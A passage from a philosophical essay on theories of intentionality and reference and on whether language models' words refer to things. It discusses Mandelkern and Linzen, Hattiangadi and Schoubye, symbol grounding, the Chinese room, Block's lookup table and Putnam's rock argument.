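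Davidson also argued in 1975 that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts. He thought that someone with beliefs must understand that a belief can be mistaken, and that people could get this idea only from communicating. If so, nobody has thoughts first and interprets others afterwards. This would be a vicious circle if he had wanted to explain thought in terms of interpretation. But he didn't think that anyone could reduce concepts such as belief to physical ones, and hoped instead to show how belief, meaning and truth depend on one another. His critics can accept much of that and still ask how thought and interpretation got started. His view also implies that a cat watching a mouse hole isn't thinking about mice, since it has never interpreted anyone, and this is difficult to believe.

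### Conscious experience

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think all these theories misidentify the source of intentionality. When a person sees a red apple on a table, it seems to her that something red and round is in front of her. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that her experience has this content simply because of what it is like to have it. They asked readers to imagine someone with exactly the same experiences who had never seen an apple, such as a brain in a vat whose sensations come from a computer. It would seem to the brain, too, that something red and round was in front of it. The brain would be wrong, which is possible only if its experience presents the world as being a certain way.

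This argument is strong against theories that rely on history. The replica of Russell would have experiences from the start, and the world would plausibly seem to it to contain tables and chairs. The argument is less convincing about reference. If someone swaps the apple for an exactly similar one while the woman blinks, her experience feels the same, but she is now looking at a different apple. The feel of the experience therefore can't explain which apple she sees. Horgan and Tienson accept that reference to particular things and to kinds such as water depends partly on our relations to our surroundings. A causal constraint may therefore be necessary even if they are right about experience.

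Many thoughts also have little experience to go with them. Someone can think that Cicero was an orator without picturing him, or while repeating the words to herself and looking out of the window. Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking has a feel of its own, apart from images and sounds. In her 2018 book on the subject, Angela Mendelovici holds that the content present in experience is often thin, but that people can have richer contents derivatively, by taking the thin ones to stand for something more. However, taking one thing to stand for another seems to involve thinking about both, so she has to explain it by something already present in experience.

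Mendelovici also holds that intentionality, in its basic form, is the same thing as phenomenal consciousness. An identity can be a good explanation, as "water is H₂O" shows. If aboutness is an aspect of experience, then a creature without experience has no original intentionality. But we can't work out from a description of what an experience feels like why it presents an apple, unless the description already says that an apple seems to be there. The theory distinguishes states that have aboutness originally from states that derive it from others, but it presupposes that some experiences are of something.

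On one account, the regress of descriptions ends in experiences that don't need an interpreter. The evidence for this is introspection and examples like a brain in a vat to which it seems that there is an apple. Someone who explains intentionality by biological function can reply that it seems this way to the brain only because brains of that kind evolved to recognise things. This reply isn't available if the brain came together by accident.

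### Searle and the circle of mental concepts

In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, John Searle described mental states by their conditions of satisfaction, without trying to avoid circularity. A belief that it is raining is satisfied if it is raining, and a desire for rain is satisfied if it rains. An intention to open an umbrella is satisfied if the intention leads the person to open it. For Searle, the whole state is satisfied or not, as an order is when someone obeys or ignores it, whereas logicians say that an object satisfies a predicate, as a cat satisfies "is a cat".

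Mental states also differ in their direction of fit, Searle's term for whether the state should match the world or the world should match the state. A belief that it is raining is mistaken if it is dry outside, but a desire for rain is not mistaken if it stays dry. This distinction lets Searle describe what a belief and a desire about the same rain have in common without treating them alike.

Some conditions of satisfaction involve causes. A person's experience of seeing a yellow station wagon is satisfied only if there is a yellow station wagon in front of her and it is causing that very experience. Searle used this to answer Putnam. Oscar can use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff as the liquid causing his experiences, and his twin can do the same with his own. Since their experiences are different and have different causes, the conditions pick out H₂O for one and XYZ for the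 other. On this view, both conditions are in the head, even though the liquids that satisfy them are outside it.

This is an anchored description, with the experience as its anchor. It needs no outside interpreter if experiences have their conditions of satisfaction by nature, as Searle believed. It also has the problem of kinds, because Oscar's condition includes the phrase "same kind of stuff", and he has to mean the same chemical kind rather than some other kind, such as the same kind of drink.

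Conditions of satisfaction can't explain aboutness without presupposing it. If we ask why rain is the condition of satisfaction for a certain belief, the answer is that it is a belief about rain. Searle openly acknowledged this, and regarded intentionality as a basic feature of the mind that we can't analyse into simpler features that don't involve it. We can explain one mental concept only by using others from the same group. He also thought that mental states are biological states produced by the brain, so he expected science to discover how brains come to have beliefs, but he denied that this discovery would define belief in other terms.

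Kripke has some sympathy with this attitude about reference, and quotes Bishop Butler's remark that "Everything is what it is and not another thing." He thinks that attempts to analyse a concept like reference without mentioning it are very likely to fail, but that one has to judge each attempt individually. The failures so far don't show that success is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no causal theory is generally thought to have separated the causes that give a thought its content from those that don't, and that each attempt risks reintroducing meaning. This is some evidence for Searle, although chemists had no explanation of valence for decades and were right to keep looking for one.

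In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam thinks that even geologists rely on human interests when they say what caused what, so philosophers can't use their causal claims to explain intentionality without circularity. But even if our interests determine what we call the cause of a landslide, rocks fell down hillsides long before humans existed.

The following table applies the test to each account.

| Account | What makes a word or state about something | Where the explanation uses aboutness |
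|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical chains | Someone names a thing or a sample, and others pick up the word | In Kripke's intention to keep the earlier reference, and in thinking of a sample as one kind of thing |
| Reliable correlation | Things of that sort reliably cause the state | Not in the correlation, but often in the choice of normal conditions or in the teacher's intentions |
| Asymmetric dependence | Other causes of the state depend on one basic cause | Not in Fodor's conditions, but perhaps in the reason they hold and in the choice of relevant causes |
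| Biological function | Similar states helped ancestors to survive by responding to such things | Not in natural selection, which may leave several contents open |
| Lewis's interpretation | The best overall assignment of beliefs and desires gives the state its content | Not in the physical facts, but perhaps in the reason for using these standards |
| Davidson's interpretation | The best interpretation of what a speaker says and does assigns the content | In the attitude of holding sentences true, and in the need to interpret others |
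| Conscious experience | Some experiences present the world as being a certain way | In the experiences, whose aboutness the theory locates but doesn't derive |
| Searle's conditions of satisfaction | The state has a condition that the world can meet or fail to meet | Throughout, because Searle denies that anyone can analyse aboutness in other terms |

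## Whether the words of language models refer

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Some models are trained on nothing else, so their only contact with horses is through sentences containing words like "horse". If a regress of definitions has to end outside language, it is hard to see where it could end for such a model.

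Suppose a language model produces the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Gödel proved this, so the sentence is a mistake about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano only if "Peano" refers to him when the model produces it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) distinguishes the question of whether the word refers to him from the question of whether the model itself refers to anyone, as a speaker does. Even if the word refers to Peano, it doesn't follow that any state inside the model is about him or that the model understands the sentence. A printed encyclopedia, for example, contains words that refer to Peano but doesn't understand them.

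### Learning words from other words

During training, a program gives the model part of a text, such as "the cat sat on the", and the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control its calculations, to make the token that actually came next, "mat", more probable in that context. The model handles each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. A model might therefore learn that "Peano" often occurs near "axioms" and "arithmetic", but it has learned about those words in the same way, from the words that occur near them. It seems to be in the position of someone with a dictionary that defines words only with other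 words.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She can look up a string of characters, but she finds only more strings and never learns what any of them mean. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them.

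Harnad was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. One such program from 1968, SHRDLU, obeyed instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a virtual world, because its programmer had connected "block" with the virtual blocks. Harnad hoped to solve the problem by combining symbols with neural networks, which learn from data. Language models are neural networks, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for the models' vectors. The vectors are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols, since they reflect how people use words. But they reflect a pattern among words, and a pattern reveals little about the things that have it, as Newman's example of the teaspoons showed.

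In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. Reynolds summarises their best-known example in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026). Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages along an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and starts impersonating one of the correspondents. Bender and Koller conclude that, because the octopus has never seen either island, its messages have no connection with what the two people are discussing.

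People who deny that language models' words refer mainly argue that nobody could learn what words mean from text alone, and some mathematical results support this. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes a proof that in some possible languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text couldn't work out which expressions refer to the same thing. But someone can refer to a thing by two names without knowing that it is the same thing, as the ancient Greeks did when they called Venus both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus".

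Another response to Bender and Koller is that relations between words are enough for meaning. This is most plausible for a word like "and". Perhaps anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", means *and* by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an AND-gate, an electronic component that switches on only when both its inputs are on, has the same pattern. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B already express something that could be true. The response is even less promising for names. If the only sentence connected with "Peano" is about proving that arithmetic is incomplete, the relations between the words fit Gödel better than Peano.

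### Inheriting a reference

Mandelkern and Linzen think the comparison with Harnad's dictionary leaves out where the words came from. They adapt Putnam's ant example to make the point. At a picnic, you see that ants have traced the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who is taking a logic class, then texts you the same words. Although the patterns look alike, Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything.

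Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved the theorem in 1931. He has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke differs from the ants because of how he came by the name, and that a model could come by it in the same way:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is false.
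2. It refers to him because Luke belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A model could learn the name from the same article.
4. So if the model belongs to that community too, its "Peano" also refers to Peano.

On this argument, the dictionary example is misleading because the words in a Chinese dictionary do refer to things, even if a particular reader can't find out which. A model's training text likewise consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen hold that this history can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it.

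They don't claim to have shown that models belong to our linguistic community, but they think a model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation is some evidence that it does. One might require members of the community to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to meet this requirement, since it concerns connections between words.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would probably say that Izzy has referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things, but weaker evidence that a model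 can refer, because Izzy presumably wants to get out, and wanting is one of the attitudes that sceptics think models lack.

If the argument succeeds, a model borrows its references as Martha borrowed "Einstein" from Joe. This account isn't circular, because the chain for "Peano" goes back to people who didn't learn the name from a model, but it doesn't explain how those people refer to him.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to cite a difference. If we ask why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, we can answer that people here have always used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But the history doesn't provide a difference that explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every glass of water also contained oxygen.

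We could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" in their scientific work only for pure samples of H₂O. Ostertag replies that chemists aren't so strict. A chemist who asks for more water for a warm bath will accept a less exact mixture than one studying how different isotopes react. The theorist would have to explain why ordinary speakers defer to some of these uses and not others, without mentioning what anyone has in mind.

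This is Devitt's qua-problem again, and a version of it arises for Peano, because the history of his name also involves his beard, his childhood and the parents who chose "Giuseppe". The problem is serious for anyone who wants to explain all reference by history, but less so for someone who wants to explain only how models borrow reference, because the people who first used the name for Peano may have settled that it referred to him rather than his beard. A model would then only need to take over their use, though Ostertag points out that, for Kripke, this requires an intention to use the name as they did. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions, or if reference did not require them, but he doubts that either is true.

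### Whether a word needs somebody's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the missing intentions settle the matter. Their argument has two premises:

1. A model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model produces them with certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models can't have those intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore their outputs are meaningless.

On this view, neither the ants' "Peano" nor the model's "Peano" refers to anything. People may learn from a model's output that bats can fly, but they do so by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

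The main evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners, who can all see that it is a cricket bat, would naturally assume she meant that, and on that interpretation she would be right. Yet most people would judge that she has said something false, apparently because she meant the animal. Pronouns work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman might be wearing the glasses, and either might own them.

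These examples show that an intention can select one of the meanings a word already has, but not that a word with only one established use needs an intention every time it appears. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue more generally that marks on a page could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply to them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They think the speaker's intentions determine which variety of English she is using.

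Conventions depend on people's attitudes, but whatever produces a particular sentence may not need to have attitudes. Suppose a departure board in Palermo displays "Catania: 20 minutes late". A computer assembled the message from data about the train, and nobody intended to say that this train would be late. The message still seems to be about Catania, and it is false if the train is on time.

One could reply that the people who designed the board intended its messages to be about trains and cities. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives a similar answer for language models, tracing the meaning of their outputs to their designers' intentions. This avoids attributing intentions to the models. But the designers of a departure board know which cities it can display, whereas the developers of a language model may never have heard of Peano. They may intend, more generally, that the model produce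 English. That might be enough to give "Peano" its usual reference, but it wouldn't settle which kind of bat the model's output was about.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* relies on a causal theory inspired by Kripke. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he holds that chains of communication connect the names in a model's answers to the things the writers of its training text meant. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* objects that this strategy is needlessly controversial. Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) begins with Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms of description theories and argues against looking to intentions to explain what makes a model's words refer.

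Some defenders of this approach compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, although the photocopier doesn't intend anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, because copying preserves the meaning Carson gave her words, but they deny that training does the same. If people had always spoken English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings, the same patterns of words would have produced the same model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model isn't sensitive to what its training text means.

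That seems right, but it doesn't show that the output is meaningless. A photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, since it would have printed the same marks if Carson had written in English* and her book had meant something else. Yet they accept that its copies have meaning. The more important difference is that a model produces sentences nobody has written before. It may preserve the reference of "Peano" in such a sentence, but it can't have copied the meaning of the whole sentence.

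### Whether models lack the intention

The second premise faces different objections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require a speaker to think explicitly about conventions, which many children can't do. An implicit intention is enough, and a speaker has one if her thought explains what she says. For example, Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the cricket bat, and her concept of the animal led to her remark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why nothing similar happens in a language model.

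A language model first assigns "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, then calculates another from the surrounding words. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these two vectors. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". So a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat when the context does. This isn't enough for an intention, but it removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't have one, namely that it uses the same vector for both kinds.

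Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that tokens often don't correspond to words. A model might divide "Peano" into "Pe" and "ano", neither of which is a name. But people read names letter by letter when they first learn to read, and letters don't refer to anything either. This would be a serious problem only if the model never treated the pieces together as a name.

A third reason is that training rewards a model for predicting tokens. They argue that any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to follow which, and that its only intention is to predict the next one. They add that the mathematics would be the same if the tokens stood for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. This is a good reason not to infer an intention from fluent text. However, the goal of training doesn't determine what a model has to learn to reach it. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model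 could learn to represent what writers intend because this helps it predict what they will write next. Representing someone else's intention is not the same as having one, so this suggestion doesn't settle the second premise either.

Lewis's and Davidson's theories of interpretation offer another way to attribute intentions. If someone has an intention whenever the best interpretation of her behaviour attributes one to her, a model might have intentions without any inner state that resembles Sita's concept of a bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for a particular kind of inner cause, so they would not accept this approach.

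Their treatment of "Peano" comes surprisingly close to the view they reject. Their version of Luke is Lucy, who gets the name from an unreliable mathematics website. They say that she defers to the page's author because she acquired her concept of Peano by reading the page, can combine it with her other concepts, and is disposed to express the resulting thoughts using the name "Peano". So the intention that connects her word with Peano depends on where her concept came from. If a concept can get its reference from a web page, they need to explain why no state of a model could get its reference from text too. Perhaps models cannot combine concepts and act on the results as Lucy can, but that would be a difference in how Lucy and the models use what they have read, and would not show that text is the wrong kind of source.

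### The dominant source

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also reject the intention requirement. They think philosophers have based theories of reference too closely on humans and need to adapt them before applying them to machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the book's principle that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training.

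This gives the expected result for a model that has learned from ordinary books. Much of the information those books connect with "Peano" comes from Peano's life and work, so the name refers to him. Luke's article, however, contains one piece of information, that someone proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931, and this seems to come from what Gödel did. If a model learned only from that article, the dominant source of its information would arguably be Gödel, and its "Peano" would refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that it refers to Peano, because the article's author got the name from people who used it for him. Cappelen and Dever could say that Peano is the source of the name in the article, but their principle concerns the source of the information, which can be different.

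Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different problem for the view that a name refers to the dominant source of what a model has learned in connection with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and perhaps none of them is the dominant source, in which case the name would refer to no one. If the dominant source is the boxer Muhammad Ali, then a model that tries to tell a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would be making a statement about the boxer's score instead.

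A theorist could answer that the relevant information is in the customer's record, which the model uses to produce the message. This is sensible, but it changes the principle, because the model received the record long after training. Any theory of names will have to allow for information that the model receives after training. Suppose a user types, "My hamster is called Peano. Write him a birthday poem." If "Peano" refers to anything in the poem, it surely refers to the hamster, although nearly all the training text that mentioned Peano was about the mathematician.

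Inheritance can explain this too, since the user has already named the hamster. But the poem has causal links with both the hamster and the mathematician, so we still have to explain why "Peano" refers to the hamster rather than the mathematician. If a human had written the poem, we would say that she meant the hamster. For a model, we could point out that if the user had called the hamster Gauss, the poem would have been about "Gauss". This explanation doesn't mention what the model intends, but it is incomplete. The poem would also have been different if the user had asked for it in Italian, and "Peano" doesn't refer to the user's choice of language.

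Cappelen and Dever's principle is most vulnerable to the more general objection that most effects don't represent their causes, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye note. Calling the cause a source of "information" helps only if the theorist can explain why, for the model, that information is about Peano.

### What the vectors represent

Accounts based on function could explain reference without circularity, because they appeal to what a state is for. They apply most directly to embeddings, the vectors inside a model, and what they imply about whether an embedding refers may not hold for a word in the output.

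Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a version of Millikan's theory to a single algorithm for producing embeddings. Umeå University's notice for a talk of the same title identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which dates from 2013 and was one of the first such methods to be widely used. Word2Vec is a convenient place to start because it is much simpler than a chatbot. It does not adjust a word's vector to the surrounding words, and it is not trained further on human feedback.

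Mallory argues that embeddings both describe and direct, a combination Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation. They describe the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding for "Peano" represents facts about the name, such as that it often occurs near "axioms", and isn't about the man. "Peano" could still refer to him in the model's output. Similarly, a lexicographer's index card recording that "Peano" often occurs near "axioms" would be about the name, even though the name refers to a mathematician.

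Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about larger models. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including connections with the senses and with other people's use of words, and argue that the problem Harnad raised is about reference. On their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. They think a model can acquire such functions when developers train it to produce more answers like the ones human raters preferred. If the raters keep rejecting "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", training will favour states that help the model produce a truer sentence.

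But raters reward what they believe, so if they all shared Luke's mistake, they would reward the false sentence. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that a model's states at first represent statistics about which words occur together, and that training on human feedback redirects them towards human beliefs, not the world. This conclusion is probably too sweeping, because a rater who checks an answer in a library lets the facts influence the rating, but it is a fair objection to the claim that ratings alone are enough. Pleasing raters and being right about Peano may often lead to the same reward, as with the frog's flies and small dark things.

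Schüle doubts that such feedback changes the internal representations much, and thinks it mostly controls the output. This judgement was about the models of 2024 and may be less accurate now, because developers rely more on training that rewards results.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects the functional approach for a different reason. He argues that organisms achieve grounding when they encounter a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection without creating it. If he is right, nothing that happens to a model during training could ground its states. This would explain why a hungry frog has a stake in flies that a model doesn't have in Peano. But Luke's only stake in Peano is passing his logic class, so it is less clear that his use of the name depends on having a stake.

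### Images, tools and action

Many current models accept images, search the web, run programs and control other software or robots. The premise that a model receives only text is therefore false of these models, but it doesn't follow that their words refer.

One way to train a model on images is to show it images paired with captions and have it predict which pairs belong together. The model learns to give related images and captions similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such training is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A photograph of Peano reaches the model as another set of numbers, and connecting those numbers with his name relates one input to another. The photograph links the model causally to Peano, but books already did. The theorist still has to explain why the resulting state is about Peano rather than his beard or photographs that look like this one.

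Images make more difference to ambiguous words. Suppose a model receives a photograph of Sita's window and produces "A bat is stuck in the window." If it then recommends calling a wildlife rescuer, it has probably misclassified the cricket bat as an animal, and we have some reason to interpret its sentence as Sita's listeners should have interpreted hers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would dispute whether the recommendation also reveals an intention.

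Tools weaken another of their examples. They ask how to get from Jackson Heights in Queens to New York University, and contrast Sita, who remembers the subway route, with a model that has no memories of either place and calculates probable tokens. A model with access to a map can look up the route and base its answer on that. It still produces the answer token by token, so their argument from the way models process text is unchanged, but the model now has more than word patterns to draw on.

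A model that acts can also introduce a name that it didn't inherit. For example, a model controlling a warehouse robot might find a damaged crate, record it as "Q7", and send the robot back to it the next morning, without any person using the label or reading the records. If the label refers to the crate, neither Luke's kind of borrowing nor a user's intention can explain why. The label's connection with the crate helps explain where the robot went, which was Devitt's reason for caring about reference. A sceptic could reply that a key helps explain which door opens without referring to the door. An answer would depend on whether the label does more for the model than a key does for a lock, for instance by allowing the model to record something false about the crate and correct it later.

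Reynolds argues that correction needs its own account, because a model's word can refer to something even if the model has no way to discover a new mistake about it. He considers a model together with the records, tools, sensors and reviewers available for a task. This combination has what he calls corrective control only if it can detect and repair new errors. A laboratory instrument and a model working from text alone might both produce "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the laboratory can check its reading against standards and recalibrate the instrument.

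Reynolds draws testable predictions from this. Access to records should help most when a model lacks a record, and checking its answers for consistency should help most when they conflict. Images should help with some recognition tasks before they help with precise measurement. Human ratings should make conversation more agreeable before they make it more accurate. If every addition improved every kind of task equally, that would count against his distinctions.

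None of this determines whether "Peano" refers to Peano. Suppose a model with a search tool looks up the incompleteness theorem, finds Gödel's name and withdraws its earlier sentence. If that sentence was about Peano, it was about him before the search. Luke could correct himself in the same way, and he would be correcting something he had already said about Peano.

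## What inspecting internal states can show about understanding

The words in a printed encyclopedia refer to things, but the encyclopedia has no internal states that change when someone asks it a question. A language model has such states, and researchers with access to the model can record every number in them. People have drawn opposite conclusions from these records.

The argument from unreadable states denies that the model understands:

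1. If a system understands something, people who inspect its internal states can find out what those states mean.
2. Nobody can find any meaning in this system's states, which look like long lists of numbers.
3. Therefore the system doesn't understand anything.

The argument from mapping says that it does:

1. If people can map a system's internal states onto things in the world, the system understands those things.
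2. People can map this system's states onto things in the world.
3. Therefore the system understands those things.

### States that nobody can read

Ada understands the sentence "Etna is a volcano", but a scientist who recorded her neurons while she read it would see only cells firing at different rates. If unreadable internal states ruled out understanding, they would rule it out for people too. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) remarks that we can log people's thoughts only piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour and occasionally from known correlations between brain states and thoughts. He thinks AI systems give us a head start, because researchers can know almost everything about the calculations inside them.

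One could weaken the first premise to require only that somebody could, in principle, find the meaning with better methods. Ada would then presumably pass. But the second premise would have to be that nobody could ever find meaning in the model's states. Nobody has found it yet, but that is poor evidence that nobody could.

A further difficulty is that a programmer can scramble the numbers a program stores without its users noticing any difference. Suppose a simple program tracks a cat in a house whose four rooms form a ring. It stores 0 when the cat is in the kitchen, 1 for the hall, 2 for the study and 3 for the bedroom. Whenever a sensor detects that the cat has moved on to the next room, the program adds 1, going from 3 back to 0. A programmer now replaces 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 0, 3 and 1. She changes the rules to match, so that 2 leads to 0, 0 to 3, 3 to 1 and 1 to 2, and the program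 prints "kitchen" when it stores 2.

The same method works for any program. If f is the rule that takes the program from one state to the next, and E is the code, the new rule f′ must satisfy:

f′(E(s)) = E(f(s)) for every state s.

A code for four states is easy to break, but a code for billions of states could be impossible to break in practice. If a system could understand something only when an inspector could read its states, encrypting those states would destroy its understanding. Giving the inspector the key would then restore that understanding without changing the program.

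Someone who thinks that neither version of the cat program understands anything can accept this, but they need a reason other than unreadability, because the original version was readable. The example also doesn't show that any two programs with the same behaviour are equal in understanding. Encryption changes how the states look, but each state still corresponds to one in the original program, and so do the transitions between them.

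Examining internal states may also not be enough to show what they are about. If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, nobody could discover what Oscar's "water" refers to by examining only his head. Chalmers notes that someone inspecting an AI system may then need to know about its surroundings too. But he suggests that the inspector could often use a description such as "the clear liquid around here", whose content depends only on what is inside the system.

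### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, described someone who can read every symbol and every rule of a program and still finds no meaning. He was arguing against the claim that some programs written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale understood stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, but it arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

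Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, that another contains questions about it, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

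Defenders of the systems reply attribute understanding to the whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, rather than to the man alone. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Even if the man in the Chinese room wouldn't understand Chinese, some part of him might. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares the room to a computer running two programs at once. The man's brain supports one organised system, and the causal links between the marks on paper support another, so Chalmers would expect two minds. Shagrir argues that the available theories allow a single physical system to implement several complex programs at once. If running the right program were enough for having a mind, such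 a system might have several minds, and Shagrir takes this as a reason to doubt that running the right program is enough.

Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems and says they are completely different. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to suppose the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the question at issue.

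This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the systems reply to prove that the room understands. But the example doesn't prove that the room lacks understanding either, because both sides expect the man not to understand Chinese, just as nobody expects one of Ada's neurons to understand English. To rule out understanding in the whole system, Searle needs a separate premise. He supplies it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, where he argues that programs are purely formal and minds have content, so a program can't by itself be a mind. But a computer running a program is a physical machine whose states have causes, some of them outside it, and the theories of reference that appeal to causes or functions apply to those states.

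### Good answers from a lookup table

Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave exactly alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information. His example is a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. A person could type only finitely many things in that time, so the machine's programmers could in principle write a sensible reply to each of them, then to everything the person might type next, and so on. The machine looks up the conversation so far in a table of these replies and prints the one stored there.

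The table would be too large to build. If people had 1,000 things they could say at each turn, a twenty-turn conversation could go in 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ ways. But Block's argument doesn't depend on anyone building the machine. The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person, even though its programmers would have done all the thinking.

Chalmers's 1996 paper describes a simpler pair of machines that behave identically, though only one tests for primes. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second works through a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero whatever the result.

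We judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour partly because we know that they don't carry tables like the one in Block's machine. This weakens the objection that we should judge the machine by its behaviour too, and so shouldn't call it unintelligent. The size of the table also limits what the example shows about real systems. No computer could store 10⁶⁰ conversations, so a model that copes with long, unfamiliar ones must use a method that needs less storage. Its behaviour is good evidence of that, but we have to look at its internal states to find out whether it relies on a representation of the cat's position, say, or on a large collection of shallow rules about words.

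### Rocks and walls

Matches between a system's internal states and things in the world are easy to find, so finding one may not show that the system understands. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers sets out the reasoning in a 1996 paper.

Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings constantly affects it, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ cover all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on up to s₇. We then define:

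a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we map a onto A and b onto B, the rock has followed the automaton's rules. *Searle's Wall* (2013) explains Searle's similar claim that some pattern of molecule movements in his wall has the same structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program.

We can use the same trick to map the rock's states onto a cat's positions. If the cat moves between the kitchen and the hall every minute, we can let a stand for the kitchen and b for the hall. The rock's states then match the cat's position for seven minutes, but the rock doesn't understand where the cat is.

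Lewis could object that a and b are artificial, because he believed that some classes are objectively more natural than others. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction of this kind that could rule them out, and relies instead on what would have happened in other circumstances. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to state b whenever it was in state a, however it had got there. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that we had assigned to neither a nor b. And if the cat had fallen asleep in the kitchen, the rock would still have gone into b. A fuel gauge's needle, by contrast, would have been lower if there had been less petrol in the tank.

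Chalmers admits that this requirement is weaker than it looks. A rock combined with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it would implement every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs makes this harder, because the system must be one that would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. But a system could still pass by recording all its inputs. For example, the machine that always outputs zero would count as testing for primes if someone added a dial and a recorder.

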